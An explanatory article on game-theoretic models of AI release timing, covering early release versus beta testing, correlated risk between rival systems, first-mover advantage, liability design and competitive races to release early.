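# When rival firms release risky AI systems: correlated risk, first-mover advantage and beta testing

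## What does a firm weigh when it decides when to release a risky AI system?

A company must choose when to release a new AI system before it knows how the system will behave in use. The behaviour of large AI models emerges from training rather than design, and even their developers understand little of how the finished models work. A system that looks ready may turn out to help attackers or act against its developer's intentions. Testing reveals some of these faults, but it takes time, and a competitor with a similar system may release first in the meantime. Economists treat such choices as timing games, in which each player chooses when to act. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the release of AI systems as a timing game.

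Their game has two firms, each with one system, and two periods. In the first period, a firm can either put its system on the general market before testing is complete (*early release*) or try it internally or on a limited group of users to learn whether it is safe (*beta testing*). A firm that beta tests can then release the system in the second period or drop it. A safe system never causes a catastrophe, and an unsafe one always does, in the period of its release. This assumption is crude, since real systems are safer in some uses than in others, but it keeps the arithmetic manageable. Before any evidence comes in, each firm assigns the same probability, the *prior risk* λ (lambda), to its own system being unsafe.

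### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

A firm that spends the first period testing a system that was safe all along loses that period's profit. How much this loss matters depends on the *weight on the second period*, δ (delta), which is how much later payoffs count relative to present ones. The unit of payoff is the profit that a safe system earns in one period with the market to itself. At δ = 0.5, a unit of profit in the second period is worth half a unit in the first. The weight can exceed 1 if the second period stands for many years of sales.

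The firm weighs the gains from release against its *liability*, L, the cost to it of an unsafe release. If L is 3, one disaster costs the firm three periods of undisturbed profit. The *social harm*, D, is the total cost to society and is at least as large as L. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gives reasons to expect D to be much larger than L. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who never bought the product. Some of it, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, is too diffuse to attribute to one company, and the worst accidents could cost more than a company or its insurer can pay.

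The decision also depends heavily on whether the firm can reverse a mistake. Choi and colleagues assume *reversible release*, meaning that once harm appears, the firm withdraws the system and the harm stops. Early release then works as an experiment with a limited loss. This assumption fits a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers better than a model that anyone can download and keep.

A firm also weighs when its rival might release. Suppose that one firm releases early, its system proves safe, and the other firm releases a period later. The early firm keeps a market share of k, between one half and 1, and the latecomer gets the rest. This larger share for the early firm is the *first-mover advantage*. At k = 0.7, the latecomer gets 30% of the market instead of the 50% it would have had if both had released together. Choi and colleagues trace the advantage to several sources, including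 user data that improve the product and the cost to customers of switching. Askell and colleagues are less sure that the advantage exists. A company that comes second can free-ride on the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules, and some scholars hold that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, k is close to one half (or below it, outside the model's range) and firms have much less reason to hurry.

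Finally, a firm weighs what it can learn about whether its system is safe. The *test precision*, β (beta), is the probability that a beta test detects an unsafe system. Safe systems always pass, so a failure proves that the system is unsafe, but a pass only makes it more likely to be safe. A release reveals more than a test, because by the end of the period everyone, including the rival, knows whether the released system was safe. If the two systems are alike, the rival learns something about its own system without taking any risk. Waiting in order to learn this way is called *free-riding on experimentation*. Firms can't learn from each other's beta tests in the same way, because each keeps its results private.

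### Learning from a test, and from a rival

When a firm's system passes a safety test, the firm should lower its estimate of the danger using Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a belief on evidence. For example, if 100 systems have a prior risk of 40% and the test has a precision of 75%, the test catches 30 of the 40 unsafe systems and misses 10. All 60 safe systems pass, so 10 of the 70 systems that pass are unsafe, and the firm should lower its estimate from 40% to about 14%. In symbols, the new estimate is λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ), where λ is the prior risk and β is the test's precision.

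What a firm learns from its rival depends on the *risk correlation*, ρ (rho), which is how far the safety of one system goes with that of the other. At ρ = 0 the two are independent. At ρ = 1 they are either both safe or both unsafe. Choi and colleagues expect some correlation because developers use similar methods and adapt many of their systems from a small set of large general models. In their formula, the probability that both systems are unsafe is λ² + ρλ(1 − λ). With the same prior risk of 40%, the four possible cases have these probabilities:

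| Risk correlation | Both unsafe | Only firm 1's unsafe | Only firm 2's unsafe | Both safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 16% | 24% | 24% | 36% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 28% | 12% | 12% | 48% |
| ρ = 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Each firm's own risk is 40% in every row. Correlation changes how often the two systems fail together, and so how much a firm can learn from its rival's release. In the middle row, a firm that sees its rival's system fail should raise its estimate of its own risk from 40% to 70% (28 cases out of 40), and a firm that sees the rival succeed should lower it to 20%. If the rival's system fails but the firm's own has passed the 75% test, the two results nearly cancel out, and the estimate is about 37%.

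"Correlated risk" can also mean that a disaster at one firm harms every firm, for instance by bringing down restrictions on the entire industry. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Two bakeries that buy flour from the same mill have correlated risks in the sense of ρ, because bad flour would spoil the bread at both. A fire that starts in one bakery and burns down the whole street is a risk of the second kind, because it harms the neighbour however good its own oven is. Askell and colleagues have this second kind in mind when they list "Shared Downside", meaning high losses for everyone if nobody takes care, among the factors that make cooperation on safety easier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points to recent work on firms that race under a common disaster hazard.

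The difference matters because the two kinds of risk can push a firm's interests in opposite directions. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm with a safe system gains when its rival's proves unsafe, since the rival withdraws and leaves it the whole market. If the disaster is shared, the rival's unsafe system could ruin both firms. Neither kind of risk implies the other, since one disaster may hit both firms even when their designs are unrelated, and firms with near-identical designs may each bear only the losses their own system causes.

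### Some game theory

Each firm's best release date depends on the other's, and a payoff table is the usual way to set this out. It lists what a firm earns for every combination of its own choice and its rival's. The numbers in this one are invented, and since the firms are alike, one table does for both:

| The firm's profit | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 4 | 1 |
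| Firm releases early | 5 | 2 |

If its rival waits, a firm earns 5 by releasing early and 4 by waiting. If its rival releases early, the firm earns 2 by releasing early and 1 by waiting. Early release is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is better whatever the other side does. Both firms release early and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had waited. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone. It is also a *race to the bottom*, in which both firms release early although both would earn more, or society would gain more, if both waited. The outcome with the highest joint profit may not be the best one for society, because the firms' profits exclude any harm beyond their liability.

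If the reward for releasing alone drops from 5 to 3, a firm does better to wait when its rival waits (4 against 3), but still does better to release early when its rival does (2 against 1). The game then has two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release early. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If both release early, they are in a *FOMO-driven race* (from "fear of missing out"), which occurs only if each firm expects the other to release early.

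Firms can also be too slow. Swapping the labels "waits" and "releases early" in the first table gives a game in which each firm does best by waiting, whatever its rival does. Both wait and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had released early. This is *insufficient entry*, where fewer firms release early than would maximise joint profit or welfare. It could happen to real firms if actual use taught them far more than tests could and each preferred to learn from the other's release.

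### Two older theories of timing

Economists studied both kinds of failure long before anyone applied this work to AI. The literature on rushing began with cost-cutting machinery. In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) considered two firms that must each decide when to adopt an invention that lowers production costs. The first to adopt takes profits from the other, but the cost of adopting may fall with time, so each firm weighs an early gain against a cheaper purchase. In another article that year, *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*, Reinganum showed that even identical firms with perfect information adopt one after another, for purely strategic reasons. Firms in this theory commit to their dates at the start. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let firms react to each other, and the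 first mover's extra profit disappeared. Suppose June is the ideal date for a leader. If one firm plans to adopt in June, the other prefers to lead by adopting in May, so the first moves to April, and so on until leading is no more profitable than following. Smirnov and Wait (2013) note in *Innovation in a generalized timing game* that the first adoption then comes much earlier than a monopolist would choose. These *preemption games* do not always end in a rush. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain from moving first is small enough, late adoption by both firms, the best symmetric outcome for them, is also an equilibrium.

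In the theory of *strategic experimentation*, the advantage lies with players who let others go first. The theory builds on the "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with one lever that pays a known amount and another whose payout is unknown until someone pulls it. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, studied this problem with many players who can learn from each other's attempts. Information then becomes a public good, and each player is tempted to leave the experimenting to others. They also found an opposing "encouragement effect": a player may experiment more today because early results bring forward other players' experiments, which it can learn from. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, kept the assumption that the risky lever is of the same type for every player, which amounts to ρ = 1, but simplified the way news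 arrives. In Bolton and Harris's model, payoffs are noisy, and good and bad news about the lever arrives continuously. In the simpler model, a bad lever never pays, so the first payout proves to everyone that the lever is good. One of their examples is a new drug that health authorities in several places could try, each learning from the others' experience. They found too little experimentation in every equilibrium where players act only on their current beliefs. Their formulas give a rough idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that a good lever pays twice the safe amount on average, and that the players discount the future at the same rate as successes arrive. Two players who cooperate keep trying until the probability that the lever is good has dropped to 25%. Two who act independently and use the same strategy stop at 33%, as a single player would.

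In Reinganum's model, firms know what the invention is worth, so they have nothing to learn by watching each other. The bandit models include learning but leave out rivalry, since one player's success takes no customers from another. A few economists have since combined rivalry and uncertainty in one model. In Bai (2022), *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, two players can study a risky project before committing to it, and the first to commit has the advantage, but neither sees what the other does or finds. Bai describes the choice as one between "being first and being right". For fairly optimistic players, there is an equilibrium in which both decide immediately without studying the project, even when study is free, because the other player could commit first while they study.

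The players in Bai's model learn nothing from each other, so they cannot free-ride. Firms can free-ride in a model that Hoppe introduced in 2000 and describes in a survey of the field, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002). In that model, the first firm to adopt a technology shows everyone whether it is any good. The firms race to be first when success is likely. When it is unlikely, they wait for each other, and the second mover does better. A slightly lower chance of success can even raise both firms' profits if it is enough to end the race.

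Hoppe had already combined preemption with learning from a rival. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci apply the combination to the release of AI systems and add features that Hoppe's model lacks. Hoppe's technology is either good or bad for all adopters, while theirs can be safe for one firm and unsafe for the other, with ρ anywhere from 0 to 1. A firm that waits can learn from its own test as well as from its rival's experience. And when a release causes harm, the firm may pay for only part of the damage.

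## When would a developer with no rival release, test first or give up?

A firm with no rival loses no customers to a competitor by waiting, but it loses a period's profit. Choi and colleagues start with this case so they can later separate the effects of competition from those of risk. The firm can release the system early, test it first and release it only if it passes, or drop it.

### What each option earns

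In a single period with no test, the firm earns 1 if the system is safe, which has probability 1 − λ, and pays L if it is unsafe, which has probability λ. The expected payoff, Es, is:

Es = (1 − λ) − λL

This is positive when λ is below 1/(1 + L). If L is 1, release pays when the risk is below 50%.

Adding a second period makes early release more attractive. A safe system earns a second period's profit, weighted by δ, while the firm withdraws an unsafe one and pays L only once:

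Early release: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

With L and δ both at 1, this is positive up to a risk of two thirds. At a risk of 60%, the firm expects to lose 0.2 in the first period (0.4 in profit less 0.6 in liability). It then expects a profit of 0.4 in the second period with no further liability, because by then it knows whether the system is safe. That leaves an expected gain of 0.2 overall. So the firm may release a system that it expects to lose money on at first, because releasing it reveals whether it is safe.

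If the firm tests first, all the safe systems pass, and so does a fraction 1 − β of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the firm's estimate of the risk falls to λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ), and it releases if the one-period payoff at this new estimate is positive. Before the test, the value of this plan is:

Testing first: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

If this is negative, the system would be too risky to release even after passing the test, so the firm does better to drop it and earn zero. The test's only cost in this model is the first period's lost profit.

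For a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems, with L = δ = 1, the payoffs are:

| Prior risk (λ) | Early release | Testing first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.52 | Release early |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.28 | Test first |
| 70% | −0.10 | 0.16 | Test first |
| 90% | −0.70 | −0.08 | Drop the system |

At 70%, 30 out of 100 such systems are safe and 70 are unsafe. The test catches 56 of the unsafe ones and misses 14. The firm therefore earns a profit on 30 systems and pays for 14 disasters, a net gain of 16 per 100 systems, or 0.16 each.

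The firm switches from releasing to testing at the risk where the two payoffs are equal. The first payoff minus the second is Es + δλ(1 − β)L. The last term is the liability for unsafe systems that pass the test and do harm in the second period. Early release avoids this liability because the firm would already have identified those systems. Setting the difference to zero gives the highest risk at which the firm releases at once, 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L). Testing is worthwhile up to a risk of 1/(1 + (1 − β)L). In the example, these limits are 0.556 and 0.833.

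The firm in this example looks reckless because L = 1 is a very light penalty for a catastrophe. At a risk of 45%, it would release at once even if it had a free and perfect test (a payoff of 0.65 from releasing against 0.55 from testing). It never tests when Es is positive, however good the test. If L were 100 and everything else stayed the same, the firm would release at once only below a risk of about 1.2%, and would give up on any system with a risk above 4.8%.

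### When is a test too weak to matter?

Choi and colleagues show that a test with a precision below δ/(1 + δ) never changes what the firm does. With δ = 1, this means any test that catches fewer than half of the unsafe systems. Suppose the test catches 40%. At a risk of 60%, early release earns 0.20 and testing first earns 0.04. At 65%, early release still earns 0.05, but testing first loses 0.04. Above two thirds, both lose money. The firm therefore releases early up to two thirds and drops the system beyond that, as it would without a test.

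The reason is the ratio of potential profit to potential loss under each option. Under early release, a safe system earns 1 + δ and an unsafe one costs L, so the ratio is (1 + δ)/L. Under testing, a safe system earns δ and an unsafe one costs δ(1 − β)L on average, so the ratio is 1/[(1 − β)L]. If the test is poor, with β below δ/(1 + δ), testing has the worse ratio. It also has the smaller profit because it gives up the first period, so whenever testing would make money, early release makes more.

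L cancels out of this comparison. Heavier liability makes the firm drop more systems, but it can't make a poor test worth using.

The formula also implies that a firm that cares more about the future needs a better test. The required precision rises from 33% at δ = 0.5 to 75% at δ = 3. This seems backwards, and it results partly from how the model counts a late disaster. The model multiplies everything in the second period by δ, including the liability L. If δ is 3 because the second period stands for many years of sales, a disaster in that period costs 3L, although a firm would presumably withdraw the system as soon as harm appeared. If the late disaster cost L just once, the required precision would be 1/(1 + δ), or 25% at δ = 3. The result is more reliable when δ is near 1, where the two formulas roughly agree.

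### How much liability would align the firm with society?

The firm's choice can differ from the best one for society in either direction, because the firm ignores some of the harm and also some of the benefit. Let C be what consumers gain in each period from a safe system, over and above the firm's profit of 1. For society, a safe system is then worth 1 + C per period, and an unsafe one costs D. Society's payoffs are:

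Early release: (1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD

Testing first: δ[(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λ(1 − β)D]

Dividing both by 1 + C doesn't change which is larger, or whether either is positive. It turns them into the firm's own payoffs, with D/(1 + C) in the place of L. The firm therefore makes the socially best choice at every level of risk if its liability is:

L = D/(1 + C)

Suppose that consumers gain as much as the firm does (C = 1) and that a disaster costs society 4. The right liability is 2, half of the harm. With δ = 1 and a test that catches 80%, liability moves the firm's limits as follows:

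| Liability (L) | Releases at once below | Tests first up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (too low) | 0.385 for society, 0.556 for the firm | 0.714 for society, 0.833 for the firm |
| 2 (D/(1 + C)) | 0.385 for both | 0.714 for both |
| 4 (the full harm) | 0.385 for society, 0.238 for the firm | 0.714 for society, 0.556 for the firm |

With a liability of 1 and a risk of 50%, the firm releases early because that earns it 0.5, compared with 0.4 from testing first. Society gains nothing on average from the early release and would have gained 0.6 from testing. With a liability of 4 and a risk of 60%, the firm drops the system because testing first would lose it 0.08. Society would have gained 0.32 from the test and later release.

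Making a firm pay for all the harm it does can be a mistake, because the firm would then bear all of the harm while collecting only half of the benefit. Full liability is correct when C is zero, meaning the firm captures everything its product is worth. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes this. Its single developer charges users the most they are willing to pay, so making the developer pay for the full harm to others leads it to the right decisions, as long as it agrees with society about the risks.

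A court or regulator would struggle to apply the formula because it would need estimates of both D and C. The firm also responds to the amount it expects to pay, which depends on whether claims succeed. The International AI Safety Report (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harms from AI, partly because victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility. If only one claim in four succeeds, a firm that nominally owes the full harm of 4 expects to pay 1, and it releases too early. Excessive caution is possible in the model, but a firm whose victims can seldom prove their case is more likely to release too early than too late.

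### How many people should take part in a test?

In the model of Choi and colleagues, a beta test has a fixed precision and harms nobody. A real test on users may harm them, and a larger test reveals more. Guerreiro and colleagues treat the size of the test as a choice.

If n is the number of testers and m is the smallest number that would guarantee an answer, the chance of getting an answer is (n/m)^a, where a is between 0 and 1. Because a is below 1, each additional tester raises the chance by less than the one before. If a = 0.5, for example, m/4 testers give a 50% chance.

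If the price that users pay covers the developer's own share of the expected harm, the developer skips the test and releases to everyone at once. This matches the result that a firm never tests when Es is positive. Otherwise, each tester brings an expected loss, c, which is the developer's share of the harm minus the price. Against this stands the value of knowing. With good results the developer can release to all N users in the second period, and with bad ones it can withdraw. Let G be the expected gain per user from having that choice. The developer adds testers until the last one's contribution to the chance of learning is worth exactly c. This gives the rule:

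n = m × (aRN/m)^(1/(1 − a)), up to a maximum of m

Here R = δG/c, the benefit of information relative to its cost. (In the paper, β stands for the weight on the second period, and β/(1 − β) corresponds to δ.)

Suppose that there are a million potential users, that 100,000 testers would guarantee an answer, and that a = 0.5 and δ = 1. If each tester costs the developer 10 and the answer is worth 1 per user, R is 0.1 and the best test has 25,000 people. It costs 250,000 and has a 50% chance of producing an answer worth a million. A full test of 100,000 people would cost as much as the answer is worth. Doubling the cost per tester to 20 reduces the best test to 6,250 people.

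A developer that tests before release may still expose too many people, because society would choose a smaller test. The developer leaves out most of the harm to other people, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is also more optimistic than society about the risk. Both make its R higher than society's. If society's R is a quarter of the developer's, society's best test in the example has about 1,560 people instead of 25,000. The gap between the two test sizes widens if users overlook harms to themselves, such as the loss of a skill they no longer practise, because they pay more than the product is worth to them.

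In this model the developer never drops a risky system without first testing it on some people. The first few testers cost very little and greatly increase the chance of learning, and the results always have some chance of being good enough for release. Guerreiro and colleagues note that if running a test had a fixed cost, some systems would not be worth testing. Choi and colleagues reach a different answer for very risky systems because their test has a known limit. If the risk that a system is dangerous is 90%, and it passes a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems, the risk is still about 64%.

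Guerreiro and colleagues cite a real example, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks before deploying it more widely. They recall that many listeners at their first presentations found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about risks to society.

### What if the firm can't undo a release?

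Early release is attractive in these models largely because the firm can withdraw the system. Choi and colleagues note in a footnote that the information from an early release is worth nothing to a firm that can't withdraw. Such a firm loses L in both periods if the system is unsafe, and early release earns it only (1 + δ)Es.

If the formulas treat release as permanent, the firm releases at once only when the risk is below 0.357, down from 0.556. The upper limit for testing stays at 0.833, as long as the firm can still end the test and withhold the system. Weak tests also become useful. A test that catches 40% of unsafe systems was useless before, but now the firm uses it whenever the risk is between about 0.42 and 0.625.

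Guerreiro and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about testing. They represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so the results of a test can't improve any later decision. Testing is then pointless, and the best policy is to allow the systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. The disagreement is about whether the developer can stop a test even though it can't stop a release. A company can switch off a model that a few thousand people are testing on its own servers. If it gives those people copies of the model, one leak may make the test as permanent as a release.

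A release may also be hard to reverse even when the firm can technically switch the system off, because reversal depends on users' habits as well as on the developer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of language models in secondary schools. If these turned out to harm learning, schools might still be unable to stop students from using them.

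### Does waiting teach anything by itself?

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast a whole economy should adopt a new technology that grows more productive faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back to the old one. Society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone is using the technology, because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%.

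Under these assumptions, adoption should be slow at first and speed up later. With half of the adopting industries unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if the gap is 1.8 points. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This caution is warranted only because some industries could not switch back after a disaster. If every industry could switch back the moment disaster struck, the expected loss in the formula would be zero, and each should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive.

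The other crucial assumption is that using an AI system reveals nothing that waiting would not. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replaces this with learning by doing, in which only real use reveals harms. This generally favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, takes a similar view of AI's risks in an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote: "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn."

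In a 2024 draft of the article, Gans models a planner who chooses a rate of adoption between zero and full over two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption. If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully up to a risk of (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L) and not at all above it, where L is now society's net loss. (The draft's formula has a minus sign where its derivation gives a plus.) This limit is the same as the one for early release in the one-firm model without a test, and it equals two thirds when L = δ = 1.

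The draft compares this with "lab learning", in which knowledge comes from study over time, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. The table shows how the possibility of learning changes adoption in the first period. A planner is optimistic if they would adopt without any prospect of learning more, and pessimistic otherwise.

| Source of knowledge | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
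| Use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Time in the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

In the mixed case, the planner learns through use but cannot reverse adoption. Suppose again that L = δ = 1. A planner who puts the risk at 40% would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn. With learning, the planner should start at 75% of full adoption under the draft's payoffs, and go further only if no harm appears. A planner who puts the risk at 52% would not adopt at all without learning, but with it should start at about 46%. Both start with a partial rollout because it limits the permanent damage and may still expose the problem.

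In the one-firm model, the firm can learn from both testing and use. If β is zero, it can learn only through use, so it has the same reason to release early as the planner in Gans's model. If β is 1, a release reveals nothing that the test would not, and the firm releases early only when the first period is profitable on its own. Settling which case is closer to AI would therefore require evidence about what tests miss. Gans expects lab learning to work well where lab conditions resemble those in use, and less well where the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once everyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that society might learn something from early adoption in a few industries, but leave this to future work.

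*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model, in which a firm can scale a technology up but never back down. The model allows for a harm that becomes visible only when use is wide and enough time has passed. Neither a long trial with few users nor a brief release to millions would reveal such a harm, so a firm's system could pass both tests and the firm could still be wrong about its safety.

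In the one-firm model of Choi and colleagues, a system that fails its test is worthless. In practice, developers fix many of the faults they find, and other people can use the delay to prepare defences. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to include this by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time, but more slowly when more people use it. A firm that can repair its system gains more from testing first than the formulas above suggest, and may have good reason to test a system it would otherwise drop.

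## Why does the advantage of being first lead two rivals to release early?

A firm with no rival and a perfect safety test releases early only if it expects to profit in the first period. With a rival, the same firm may release at once even if it expects to lose money in that period. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the customers that an early firm keeps when its rival releases late.

### The two-firm game

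At the start of the first period, each firm chooses between early release and beta testing without knowing the other's choice. A firm that releases alone is in the same position as a firm with no rival. If both release, each serves half the market. Choi and colleagues halve both the profit and the liability, so a firm earns ½ instead of 1 if its system is safe, and pays L/2 instead of L if it is unsafe. They leave out price competition, so a rival takes customers away but doesn't force prices down.

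A firm whose early release proves unsafe leaves the market at the end of the first period. A firm that waited releases in the second period if its own test result and any record from its rival suggest that the system is safe enough to be profitable.

Market shares in the second period depend on which firms remain and which released first. Two firms that released at the same time split the market equally. A firm that released early and safely keeps a share k, and a rival that released later gets 1 − k. A firm whose rival has dropped out has the whole market.

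### What being first is worth

The effect of rivalry is easiest to see when the beta test is perfect (β = 1). A firm then learns nothing from early release that it would not learn from the test, so any reason to hurry must come from the rival. A firm with an unsafe system sells nothing in the second period, whether it learned of the fault from a test or a disaster.

Let P be the probability that both systems are safe and Q the probability that only the firm's own system is safe. As before, Es is the expected payoff from one period on the market alone, (1 − λ) − λL. A firm's total payoff is then:

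| The firm's payoff | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | δ(½P + Q) | δ[(1 − k)P + Q] |
| Firm releases early | Es + δ(kP + Q) | ½Es + δ(½P + Q) |

Suppose the rival waits. By releasing early, the firm takes the first-period gamble, worth Es. Its second-period profit changes only if both systems are safe, because only then does it have to share the market. In that case it gets k instead of one half. Now suppose the rival releases early. By joining in, the firm takes half of the gamble, worth ½Es. If both systems are safe, it then gets one half of the market instead of 1 − k, which is again a gain of k − ½. Choi and colleagues call this the gain from preemptive entry, Ep:

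Ep = δ × P × (k − ½)

The incentive to release early is therefore Es + Ep if the rival waits and ½Es + Ep if the rival releases early. If Es is positive, both incentives are positive and both firms release early. That is also what would maximise their joint profit, so competition changes nothing. The interesting cases are those in which Es is negative and the firms expect to lose money in the first period. Writing |Es| for the size of that loss, there are three outcomes:

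- If Ep is greater than |Es|, early release is a dominant strategy and both firms race.
- If Ep is between half of |Es| and |Es|, each firm wants to do whatever the other does. Both waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both releasing early.
- If Ep is less than half of |Es|, waiting is dominant and both firms test.

Ep is a pure transfer from one firm to the other. If both systems are safe, an early firm gains the customers its rival loses, so the firms' combined profit in the second period is the same in all four cells of the table. Their combined payoff in the first period is zero if both wait and Es if at least one releases. So whenever Es is negative, the firms together lose |Es| by racing for customers instead of waiting.

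### An example

Suppose that the risk is 55%, that L and δ are both 1, and that the systems are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), so both are safe with probability 0.45. The expected loss from a period on the market alone is 0.10. If an early firm keeps 80% of the market, Ep is 0.45 × 0.3, or 0.135, and the payoffs are:

| The firm's payoff | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.225 | 0.090 |
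| Firm releases early | 0.260 | 0.175 |

If its rival waits, a firm earns 0.26 by releasing early and 0.225 by waiting. If its rival releases early, it earns 0.175 by also releasing early and 0.09 by waiting. Both firms therefore release early without using the perfect test available to them, and each earns 0.175, although each would have earned 0.225 if both had waited.

A smaller first-mover advantage changes the outcome. The payoffs when the firms act together stay at 0.225 and 0.175, but a smaller k makes it less rewarding to go first and less costly to come second:

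| Early firm's share (k) | Payoff from releasing alone | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.170 | 0.180 | Both wait |
| 0.70 | 0.215 | 0.135 | Both wait or both release early |
| 0.80 | 0.260 | 0.090 | Both release early |

Waiting is the dominant strategy when k is below about 0.611, and a race is certain when k is above about 0.722. Between these values, either outcome can occur. The upper threshold corresponds to a 72 to 28 split between two equally safe products, which is a large advantage but not an extreme one. How close AI firms come to it is an empirical question.

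The example uses a high risk because, with L = 1 and a perfect test, a firm with no rival would release early at any risk below 50%. The same formulas show how much competition raises the highest risk at which firms release early, if k stays at 0.8:

| Liability (L) | With no rival | Certain race | Race possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11.5% | 13.8% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.28% | 1.57% |

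In each row, competition raises the acceptable odds of disaster (the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe) by the same factor, which is 1.3 for the certain race and 1.6 for the possible one. With δ = 1, these factors can't exceed 1.5 and 2, even if the first firm keeps the entire market. Liability has a much larger effect in this range, since a tenfold increase in L divides the acceptable odds by ten.

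Competition has a larger effect when more of the profit lies in the future. With perfect correlation, the two factors are 1 + δ(k − ½) and 1 + δ(2k − 1). If k = 0.8 and the second period counts five times as much as the first (δ = 5), they rise to 2.5 and 4. A short head start in a market that will last for years is worth a large risk, because the firm risks a loss in one period for an advantage it keeps throughout the second period.

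The race costs the firms money, but whether it harms society depends on D, the total harm, and C, what consumers gain from a safe system. If consumers gain as much as the firms do (C = 1), society's expected benefit from early release in the example is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, and its expected harm is 0.55 × D. Society loses if D exceeds about 1.64. With D = 4, it loses 1.3, thirteen times the firms' combined loss. With D = 1.2, it gains 0.24, and consumers are better off because of the race. For a catastrophe, the larger values of D are much more plausible.

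### Racing because the other might

Between the two thresholds for k, neither firm wants to release early unless the other does. At k = 0.7, a firm that expects its rival to wait earns 0.225 by waiting and 0.215 by releasing early. If it expects its rival to release early, it earns 0.175 by doing the same and 0.135 by waiting. In the FOMO-driven race, each firm releases early because it expects the other to, and both expectations prove correct.

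A firm needs less suspicion of its rival to justify releasing early when k is higher. At k = 0.7, a firm gives up 0.04 by waiting if its rival releases but only 0.01 by releasing if its rival waits, so it should release early if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will. At k = 0.65, that threshold is 65%. The threshold is given by 2(1 − Ep/|Es|) and falls to 50% when k is two thirds. When k is higher than that, a firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the chance at 50%, should release early, even though both firms would earn more by waiting.

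Choi and colleagues leave this FOMO-driven race out of much of their general analysis by assuming that firms settle on the equilibrium that is better for both. They say they did this mainly to shorten the exposition, and that including it greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms race. The assumption is optimistic about the firms. Two companies that can talk freely and trust each other might well settle on waiting, but these are competitors with private test results, and at k = 0.7 either will release if it sees a one-in-five chance that the other will.

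In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar problem in a race to develop a technology. Each of two firms advances until it decides to stop for good, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leading firm advances. A firm continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the gain from advancing, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

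To illustrate, the paper quotes two heads of AI companies at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks fit a FOMO-driven race, but they fit a race that is certain to happen nearly as well. In both, each firm prefers everyone waiting to everyone rushing, but only in the FOMO-driven race would a firm keep its word once it was sure of the others. At k = 0.7 it would, so a credible assurance is enough without enforcement. At k = 0.8 it would earn 0.035 more by breaking the agreement. Amodei's concern with enforcement suggests the second situation, or at least a fear that others are in it.

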